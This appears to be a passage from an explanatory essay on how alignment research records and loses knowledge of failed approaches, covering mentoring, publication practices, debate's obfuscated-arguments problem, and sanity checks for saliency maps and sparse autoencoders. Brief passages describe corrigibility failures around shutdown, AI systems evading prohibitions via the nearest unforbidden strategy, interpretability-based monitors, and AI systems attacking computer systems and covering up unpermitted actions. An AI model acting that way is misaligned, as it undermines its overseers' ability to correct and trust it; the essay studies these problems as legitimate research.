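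The inspector general questioned whether the database was worth its annual cost of about $750,000. NASA's chief engineer replied that it was, citing monthly usage figures. The survey was small and covered managers, so it may have missed engineers who found the database helpful. It also did not test whether any lesson had prevented a failure. Managers did use other sources, and about a fifth of them attended an annual seminar on project management, where they could hear about problems from the people who had dealt with them.

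Better search tools might remove one of the managers' complaints. Lee argues that researchers used to repeat failures because repeating them was easier than finding out about them, and that language models have reversed this by making huge records easy to search. The argument is plausible but untested, and Lee concedes that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing". A search tool also cannot find the lessons that most NASA centres never entered. Lee suggests labelling failures by whether the method was flawed, the idea was wrong, or nobody can tell. Such labels would help a reader decide whether to try again, but somebody would have to diagnose each failure first.

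### Journals, workshops and conference rules

The publisher BioMed Central founded the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* in 2002 and closed it in September 2017, saying that a special journal was no longer necessary because many others now published negative results. Journals may now accept such results, but that doesn't mean researchers write their failures up. A researcher looking for papers about one disease also has little reason to browse a journal whose articles have in common only that something did not work.

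Machine-learning researchers have tried workshops instead. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" series began in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The 2025 workshop, on practical uses of deep learning, asked authors to describe a problem, a method that the literature recommends for it, and what went wrong when they tried it. It also asked them to investigate why the method failed. Workshops like these can let authors publish and present work that they would otherwise abandon. But authors choose which failures to submit, and there seems to be no study of whether readers later avoid the same failures.

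STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing a different kind of policy for 2027. Its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The new rules, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions, make the submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

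These rules might help to preserve knowledge of what is difficult, although the committee did not design them to record failures. An author who has to explain a proof aloud may mention why the obvious approach doesn't work. But an author could also read out a script that an AI system wrote, and the effect of the rules is still unknown. So far, they have not kept the number of submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received.

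### What the effective remedies have in common

The remedies that got failures recorded took the decision away from people who already knew they had failed. Researchers who submit registered reports commit to a plan before they know the result, and drug companies can be fined for missing a reporting deadline. NASA's managers, by contrast, could put off recording failures until the end of a mission, when they had little to gain from it.

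People acted on news of a failure when it was clearly relevant to a decision they were about to make. A company running an expensive trial could immediately see why the failure of a nearly identical drug mattered. NASA's managers had to search for lessons without knowing whether any existed or whether the projects behind them resembled their own.

These conditions are easiest to meet when projects are large, slow and public. A researcher who tries an idea for two weeks and drops it has filed no plan and faces no deadline, and preparing a registered report could take longer than the experiment. For attempts that small, a short note explaining why the idea failed is probably more realistic. The note would be most likely to reach the next person if it appeared where people in the field already look before starting work.

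## How many newcomers, mentors and written records alignment research has

Alignment projects are often too short for a registered report. The best-known training programme gives newcomers 10 to 12 weeks, so they learn about earlier failures mainly from mentors, colleagues and whatever they can find to read.

### Full-time researchers

Nobody keeps an official count of alignment researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a blog post, estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 people working full-time in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. AI safety is slightly broader than alignment and includes, for example, protecting AI systems from attackers. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, up from 100 in 2022.

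*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations and research groups. Its estimate of each one's size is "an intuitive guess" based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. It counts only people on full-time safety teams, and estimates 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so low, and another put Google DeepMind's team above 40. In the comments, the author admits never having come across several organisations that a reader listed.

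The older figures contain errors in both directions. Readers of the 2022 estimate, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, pointed out organisations whose researcher counts seemed too high, and the author cut one from 10 to 4. But the 2025 post gives consistently higher figures for past years than the 2022 estimate did. One reader reasoned that if such revisions continue, the true number today may be 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated. The author attributes part of the upward revision to a simpler method, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. That method gives about 50 researchers for 2015, while someone who was in the field then remembered at most 30.

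There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Extrapolating the author's curve for the years since 2010, which rises by 21 percent a year, would give about 730 people.

There also seems to be no survey of how long researchers have been in the field. If their number doubled between 2022 and 2025, it grew by 26 percent a year. If growth was steady at 21 to 26 percent a year and at most 10 percent of people left each year, between 19 and 39 percent of researchers, or roughly 115 to 230 people, would have had at least five years' experience in 2025.

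By the post's figures, about 470 of the 600 researchers also worked at organisations or groups founded in 2021 or later. Many had moved from older ones, as Anthropic's founders did from OpenAI, so they weren't necessarily new to the field. But their employers have no records of their own from before 2021. Two of the oldest groups on the list closed in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the theoretical research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000.

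### Papers

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of full-time researchers. One count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by its title and abstract. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method for ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

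| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – | – |

The shares are nearly equal, but the totals differ, mainly because Silva covered seven more conferences, on general AI, language processing and ethics. Silva also removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182. This step was the least reliable: a second model made the same decision 85 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance.

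The definition of safety makes a bigger difference. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 2,874 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, more than Silva did, even though their data lacked the 2025 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS. They included work on general reliability, such as getting a program to recognise when it is unsure. Silva found that only 27 percent of the papers Roytburg and Miller called safety met the narrower definition, which centres on misaligned, misused or uncontrollable AI systems.

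By the three-conference count, three quarters of safety papers since 2019 appeared in 2025 and 2026. Researchers have had little time to find out which of the methods in these papers are dead ends.

Most of the papers also come from outside the groups where people share the field's lore. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers with full text available had one. The true share is probably a little higher, because the search used a fixed list of organisations and missed perhaps a tenth of the ties. Safety organisations also publish much of their work as blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, which these counts leave out. Silva found only two conference papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, although several organisations work on it.

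Roytburg and Miller identified 20,690 people who had written safety and ethics papers, and 78 percent of them had only one paper in the collection. Some will be students whose second paper has not appeared yet, but others have probably left the field, taking with them whatever they learned about what doesn't work.

Newcomers who rely on browsing recent papers are also unlikely to come across the older approaches. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, was MIRI's main subject. The work continued, with 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, but its share of safety papers in Silva's data fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

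Researchers outside alignment have knowledge that alignment researchers may lack. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language-processing researchers that many newcomers to interpretability pay little attention to mainstream conferences and therefore "reinvent" existing methods. A newcomer to alignment may need to learn about dead ends from two groups that don't talk to each other much.

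### Places and mentors

MATS, an independent research programme with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with established researchers from companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort up to then. Applicants need no experience in AI safety. About 2,200 people applied, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. MATS made about 120 offers, and 108 people accepted. Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly 20-fold in three years.

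MATS has only 1.2 fellows per mentor because it turns away about 95 percent of applicants. Mentors also have other jobs. Fellows work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, which is about 12 hours over the programme. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, two or three hours a week is not unusual. One interpretability mentor holds the weekly hour as a group meeting and arranges extra meetings as needed. Research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles.

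If Minsky was right that students learn about a dead end mostly by proposing it, fellows can learn about only a few in 12 hours. But *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 75 of the 98 researchers in an earlier cohort were continuing for another six months. MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If so, the programme is adding to the number of people who will have five years' experience by the early 2030s.

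Mentors also vary widely around this average. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has worked with about 60 fellows. For the summer of 2026, he planned to take about 32 candidates through a five-week online trial and then choose some for the full programme, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). His fellows can ask him why his team gave up its more ambitious plans. In Henrich's model, learners benefit from this kind of access to the best-informed person. But students in Ma's data did worse when their mentor had many students, for reasons that remain unclear.

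If only 115 to 230 technical researchers had five years' experience in 2025, MATS would have needed a large share of them to fill its 100 mentor places the following summer, and other programmes need mentors too. Some MATS mentors work on policy, so technical researchers did not have to fill every place. Even so, either the headcount is much too low or many mentors have been in the field for less than five years. These newer mentors can still teach research skills well, but they know about the failures of 2019 only second-hand.

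Applicants have a growing choice of programmes. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists ways into the field for people outside the usual academic and company routes, and most of the programmes say they require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and research topics offered by mentors at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg had been applying for research positions in the field, mostly without success, and describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Rejected applicants can learn from such lists what senior researchers think is promising, but they need other written sources to find out which ideas those researchers considered and dropped.

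### Courses and textbooks

ARENA, which trains people in the programming side of alignment research, publishes its exercises online. In the interpretability part, students reproduce well-known results, including an analysis of how the small language model GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The exercises teach the techniques well, but like the undergraduate experiments that Delamont and Atkinson described, they may leave students unprepared for a project in which one of those techniques finds nothing.

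Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) covers much more ground, including safety engineering, economics and international competition. It explains many ways AI systems go wrong, such as exploiting a flawed measure of success. Readers learn why the problem is hard in general, but much less about particular lines of research that people pursued and abandoned. Textbook writers have some excuse, because the field is young and researchers still disagree about which approaches have failed.

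The lack of such accounts is an old complaint in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott wrote that "AI as a field is starving for a few carefully documented failures". It annoyed him when researchers' reports described the improved program they hoped to write instead of the one they had built. Later students could not tell from such a report which parts had worked. McDermott thought several doctoral theses would have been better as reports on failures, since he could learn more from being told why a technique doesn't work than from reading between the lines.

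### Posts, reviews and archives

Alignment researchers have documented some failures in the way McDermott wanted, though often in blog posts that a course may not include. One example is a problem with debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides who won. Its proponents hoped lies would be easier to expose than to defend. At the end of 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up when their team tried debates between people. A dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest one could not find the error, even while knowing there was one.

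The post gave a verdict and also clearly described a specific obstacle, so other researchers could work on that obstacle. Five years later, in 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a new form of debate designed to avoid it, and proved that it does so under certain assumptions.

Much of this writing appears on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Every winter since 2019, LessWrong's members have nominated posts from the previous year, reviewed them and voted on which have proved most valuable. Authors can also explain what they now think they got wrong in their own posts. Because of the delay, readers can judge whether an idea turned out to be useful, which conference reviewers cannot do. But someone must first nominate the post, and few people are likely to nominate a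 short note about a failed experiment a year later.

Other writers have tried to cover the whole field. From 2016 to 2021, a blogger called Larks published a yearly review of alignment research to help donors decide which organisations to support. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, a small team led by Gavin Leech published what it calls "shallow reviews", which list the active research agendas with their aims, the people working on them, recent results and, often, published criticisms. A newcomer can use them to find the right person to ask. Because the reviews concentrate on work in progress, a newcomer who compares editions can see that an agenda has disappeared but may not learn why.

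Older material is also at risk when a website closes. Arbital was a site for explaining difficult ideas, and Yudkowsky wrote many pages about alignment for it before development stopped in 2017. In February 2025 the LessWrong team moved its contents to LessWrong. One short page, on the "nearest unblocked strategy", explains why adding prohibitions one by one, a natural first idea, is likely to fail. If programmers forbid an AI system from reaching its goal in one harmful way, it may choose the most similar way that they didn't forbid, which is likely to be harmful too. Yudkowsky reached this conclusion by reasoning about future systems, not by experiment, so readers have reason to check the argument.

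### Work that outsiders never see

Some researchers publish little because they already know everyone they want to reach. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Other answers were that they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Thurston's colleagues also relied on conversation, but their students could join in. In alignment research, most people who want to enter the field cannot get a place on a programme like MATS.

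MIRI deliberately kept its work private, but it had earlier published some of its failures in detail. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined several ways to make an AI system let people switch it off, and explained why none was satisfactory. One of them makes the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the off switch. The system then has no reason to stop people from using the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Anyone with a new proposal can check it for the same flaw.

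In 2018 MIRI announced that it would no longer publish new research by default. It worried that some results might help others build dangerous systems sooner, and it wanted its researchers to be able to think without considering whether each idea would be safe to share. Two years later, it announced that its main private research programme had largely failed, but outsiders did not learn why. Secrecy may have been the right choice if MIRI's fears were justified, because it is hard to explain why an approach failed without describing the approach. But now that the research team has closed, its former members may be the only people who can tell a newcomer what happened.

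AI companies have commercial reasons for holding work back. A former OpenAI employee, whom Transformer did not name, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the staff's comments were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. The former employee said the checks also affected which projects people started, since few want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish.

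This is one person's account of one company, and companies do publish some failures. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to separate the concepts in a network. A company has little to lose by admitting that a research tool was disappointing. Admitting that a safety method in one of its products does not work could hurt it more, and newcomers have more need to know about that kind of failure.

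### Independent checks

Published claims can mislead newcomers if nobody checks them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers, three about testing systems for unsafe behaviour, two about interpretability, and one about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim.

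With so few papers, the true rate could be well above zero. When none of n papers has some feature, the upper end of the 95 percent interval that Navaie used is:

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers this is 27.8 percent. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. But the calculation treats the ten papers as a random sample, and only Navaie coded them.

A larger weakness of the measure is that a new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own main claim, because nobody else has had time to attempt one. Other teams may have repeated some of the ten results later, and the pilot would not have counted their work. The pilot shows that readers rarely learn from an alignment paper whether its main result has held up when others checked it, but it does not measure how often such checks happen. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining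 risks in some detail, which gives a newcomer at least a starting point for judging where a method might fail.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 against a proposed code of good practice. All eight got zero out of two for full reporting. That score covers disclosing conflicts of interest and maintaining a way to publish corrections, as well as reporting failures along with successes, so a zero does not show that a paper left out its failures. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but they average about 0.6 out of two. That part of the code also covers giving others the materials to repeat the work, which is easier than persuading them to repeat it.

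A larger study is under way, with at least 30 papers and a second person to code them. If it also finds no independent verification, the upper limit will fall to about 11 percent.

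## Testimony and documented repetition in alignment research

Most of what is known about newcomers' beliefs when they arrive, and how long they take to learn better, comes from people who have trained them. Headcounts and reference lists do not contain this information. There are also a few documented cases in which alignment researchers ran into a problem that others had already described. In some of these, the documents give a good idea of who knew about the earlier work.

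### The same few first ideas

In the LessWrong post *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that newcomers' ideas are much more alike than funders suppose. Some people had suggested funding nearly everyone who wanted to try alignment research, as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. Wentworth replied that this works only if the newcomers try different things. He guessed that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first propose training an AI system to help align AI, such as by having it interpret another system's internals or find flaws in its plans. People who know the standard arguments less well suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they turn up. Those with a background in theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what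 people want by watching what they do. Wentworth himself started with a version of this in about 2016.

Wentworth estimated that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. That summer he had trained about a dozen people at MATS, and he thought the programme had saved the typical participant about three of those years. Participants practised attacking their own plans and argued about them in teams. They also spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea, and a third day doing the same for Yudkowsky. This exercise saves time because someone who can predict a mentor's objections doesn't have to propose an idea to learn what they are.

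Wentworth described all this as highly subjective and tentative, and the three-year figure calls for particular caution. He judged the participants' ideas himself after spending days teaching them how he judges ideas, so they would have moved closer to his standard even if it was wrong. He also had no comparison group of similar people who had not attended the programme. Enough time has now passed for someone to compare the participants' later work with that of rejected applicants, but no one seems to have done so.

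At least one newcomer had a similar experience. In a comment on the post, Nicholas Kross said that the prediction exercise and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky had ended Kross's attachment to several bad ideas. Kross had come to see them as research topics rather than ideas.

### Poor reasons and borrowed judgment

Other commenters thought that experienced researchers dismiss ideas too easily. One worried that people reject ideas that might fail, when they should reject only those that are certain to. Wentworth answered that an objection is usually one example of a whole class of failures. A newcomer may reply that the particular failure is unlikely, but a new field is full of surprises, so a plan that can't survive one will fail in practice.

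Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought that the reasons for dismissing ideas were often wrong. For example, Pope agreed that rewarding an AI system for making people smile was a terrible idea, but had never heard a clear account of the mechanism that would inevitably make it fail. Wentworth accepted that nobody could yet prove that such ideas would fail. He thought most people should still drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, while one or two look at it more closely. That would be reasonable protection against the mistake in Zollman's model, if someone does keep looking.

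The statistician Radford Neal was more worried about the mentors. When a mentor explains why a student's proposal won't work, the explanation may be wrong, but a student used to such answers is unlikely to look for the mistake. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suspected that the field had already suffered from this, because too many people had trained themselves to imagine Yudkowsky's objections and ended up thinking in a crude version of his terms.

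Wentworth replied that he gives the people he mentors little direct feedback so that they don't get used to deferring to him. He had asked them to think of him as an imaginary adviser to keep his views separate from their own. Several times when he disagreed with one participant, the participant replied that the imaginary John had objected too. That participant had evidently learned to predict Wentworth's views without always agreeing with them. It is unknown whether the other participants managed this, and people who have absorbed someone's assumptions find it hard to notice that they have.

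### Training AI to help align AI

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic the following year, objected to the list of bad ideas itself. He replied that the proposals for using AI to align AI were reasonable research directions, but that the newcomers were wrong to offer them as solutions when they were "entire research topics unto themselves".

These topics are now among the field's main ones. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher, but dissolved it a year later. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, which is close to one of the examples on Wentworth's list. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors it runs on models in use, although the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. AI agents have also begun to do alignment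 research.

Nobody had forgotten the objection to using AI to help solve alignment, which is that the helper may be misaligned too and people may be unable to check its work. Hubinger was discussing such proposals with Wentworth in 2022, before joining one of the companies that took them up. Wentworth was right that a newcomer who proposes to have AI solve the problem has not yet solved anything, and it is still unclear who would check the helper. But he seems to have been wrong to suggest that people who start with that proposal are wasting their time, unless the tools now in use turn out to be worthless.

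The post also gave hardly any reasons for the verdict. When a reader asked what was wrong with these ideas, another reader pointed to a series of essays in which Wentworth had discussed some of them, and called the essays somewhat rough. Someone who remembered only the post's title might have avoided a productive subject, as many students did after *Perceptrons*.

### Selection for easy problems

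The popularity of a research topic is weak evidence that it is worth pursuing. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argued that researchers and funders favour whatever yields visible progress. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if someone, or the system itself, has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems without anyone intending it.

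Wentworth thought that individual researchers also avoid hard problems without noticing. They glimpse the hard part, see no way to begin, turn within seconds to something easier, and find a justification afterwards. He blamed the field's recruiting, which he thought relied too heavily on students from university effective altruism clubs, and wanted more people with the technical skill of a physics PhD.

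If Wentworth is right, selection also removes the people who know most about why the problems are hard. By the time Alice leaves, she knows what the next person to try her problem needs to know. Unless she writes it down, that person will spend the same few months learning it. Bob stays and may train the next cohort, but he never learned why Alice's problem is hard.

However, Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth assumed that most alignment research avoids the hard problems, referring doubters to other essays. He also allowed that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. Debate is a poor example of an easy subject, because researchers working on it ran into the obfuscated arguments problem. MATS could test the argument because it knows what each fellow first worked on, and could check whether those who chose the hardest problems were more likely to leave.

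LessWrong's members later reviewed the post in their annual vote. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticized was "correct prioritization by tractability", and that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people at MATS. Another found his account of people turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem. Working on what is tractable is sound advice for an individual researcher, because Alice would have achieved little by staying, but it leaves the field dependent on people like her to explain why they gave up.

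### What randomization tests revealed about saliency maps

Papers have dates and reference lists, so they are better evidence of repetition than anyone's memory. The best-documented case in interpretability begins with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In the 2010s, saliency maps were the dominant way to explain image classifiers, and people often judged them by whether they looked right.

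Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on anything the network had learned. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, redrawing the map after each layer. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

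Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, passed the test. So did GradCAM, which does something similar for a late layer of the network. Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several blocks of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

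Adebayo and colleagues judged particular methods and gave a reason that applies much more widely. An explanation can look sensible because of the picture itself or the network's architecture, so researchers need to compare it with one from an untrained network.

Researchers in language processing were learning the same thing around then. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as a word's grammatical role from a network's internal activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Later researchers designed their probes and baselines to account for this.

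### How sparse autoencoders work

By 2023 many interpretability researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, the second models that they train to separate the concepts in a network. Suppose that x is a list of n numbers describing the activity in one layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, converts x into a much longer list of m numbers, z, nearly all of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, uses them to rebuild the original activity:

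x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers hope that it corresponds to one concept. Each z is then the strength with which that concept is present. In the standard version, training makes the following sum as small as possible, where x̂ is the rebuilt activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Newer versions limit the number of active directions instead. In a typical experiment on a small Google model, n is 2,304, m is 73,728, and about 160 directions are active at a time.

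Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. To measure interpretability, they have a language model read the passages that most strongly activate a direction and briefly describe what those passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to guess which new passages will activate the direction. In one common version, half of the new passages do, so random guessing would score 0.5. A high score is reassuring in the same way as a saliency map that looks right.

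### Random baselines for autoencoders

Comparisons with random networks came early but on a small scale. The Anthropic researchers who made the method popular in 2023 compared two one-layer language models, one trained and one random, and the trained model had clearly better interpretability scores. In 2024, another group found a clear difference between random networks and networks trained on chess games.

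Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the comparison on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the smallest, autoencoders for the random versions scored relatively low, as the 2023 result suggested they would. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Like the bridge designers, researchers had checked a method at a small scale and then relied on it at a much larger one.

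Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve much of the structure of its input text. The directions that autoencoders found in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words or word fragments, in late layers as much as in early ones. But in trained networks, directions in later layers were less tied to particular words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The usual interpretability score does not measure this difference.

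Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They reported an interpretability score of 0.87 for their baseline and 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. They also measured how much of the variation in activity the autoencoder could rebuild, how well a single direction could detect a concept such as a positive review, and how cleanly an edit could change one fact about a subject without disturbing others. For one widely used design, the results were:

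| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder directions kept near random | Decoder directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The baseline in the third column comes closest on two of the three measures, but it is only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, and its decoder directions can move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. The decoder can still learn a lot within this limit. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given concept, but turning it 37 degrees toward the concept raises their cosine similarity to about √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

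Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which by the same calculation allows a similarity of only about 0.3. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for detecting concepts fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance on these tests therefore does not depend on finding the right directions. Fully trained autoencoders still rebuilt significantly more of the variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on the other two measures.

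Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They mixed 3,200 invented concepts in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result. All four rebuilt about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. They present these results as a criticism of how the field tests autoencoders, and say they are not a verdict against the method.

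Both teams knowingly reused an old test. Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 paper on saliency maps as the source of their check. Korznikov and colleagues do not cite that paper, but their title closely follows its title and they cite Heap's team, so the missing reference is weak evidence that they did not know about it.

The researchers who published autoencoder results in 2023 and 2024 without a random baseline are harder to judge. The 2018 paper was well known, and the early Anthropic comparison shows that some of them had thought of the test. Chris Olah, who led much of this work, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he did so to set his approach apart from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly doubted. Some of his followers may have learned that saliency maps were unreliable without adopting the test that had shown it, though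 this is a guess. The lesson was available and the field applied it inconsistently, so "ignored" describes it better than "unknown".

Researchers who remembered only the verdict could also have made the opposite mistake of dismissing all gradient-based methods. Plain gradients were among the methods that passed in 2018, and interpretability researchers have since gone back to gradient-based methods.

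Researchers have also repeatedly tested defences against adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) with attacks too weak to expose the defences' flaws, even though earlier work on image classifiers had warned against this.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

If autoencoders find real concepts, they should also help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on some of the data and used it on the rest. They then checked whether adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods improved the results. Under normal conditions, this procedure picked autoencoders for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders gave no consistent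 advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. Simple methods could also match their apparent success at finding errors in datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues had been more hopeful a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new results "substantially more negative" than those in their previous post. They were also surprised by how few failures other people had reported, and knew of only two papers that had found autoencoders unhelpful on a practical task.

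In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a failure in its own research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the detector's training data. They hoped that a detector built from a few interpretable concepts, found by an autoencoder, would handle new tricks better than an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's raw activity. But the probe was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder direction could not even fit the training examples. One based on about 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on some chat data closed only about half of this gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful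 and harmless examples.

The post records a failure well. Smith and colleagues describe the setup in detail and admit they don't know why it failed. The network may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder fails to learn. They say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and that they might return to the work if somebody made progress on the main problems. Meanwhile they gave it lower priority and suggested the field had invested too much in it. Nine months later, Smith and others on the team announced a wider move away from reverse-engineering and said they would measure their progress by empirical feedback.

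Other researchers have kept working on sparse autoencoders, partly by using these negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the standard set of tests for autoencoders. On two of them, scores could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and Chanin advises against using either. Many of the others were too noisy to tell similar autoencoders apart, so repeating the same training three times could produce a different winner each time. The most reliable test was based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. The June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* describes a new kind of autoencoder from Anthropic's fellows programme, whose developers call the method a valuable tool.

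In explaining Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026, Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but mainly emphasizes present needs. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company wants its interpretability team to find out why. It would probably have needed that work even if autoencoders had passed every test.

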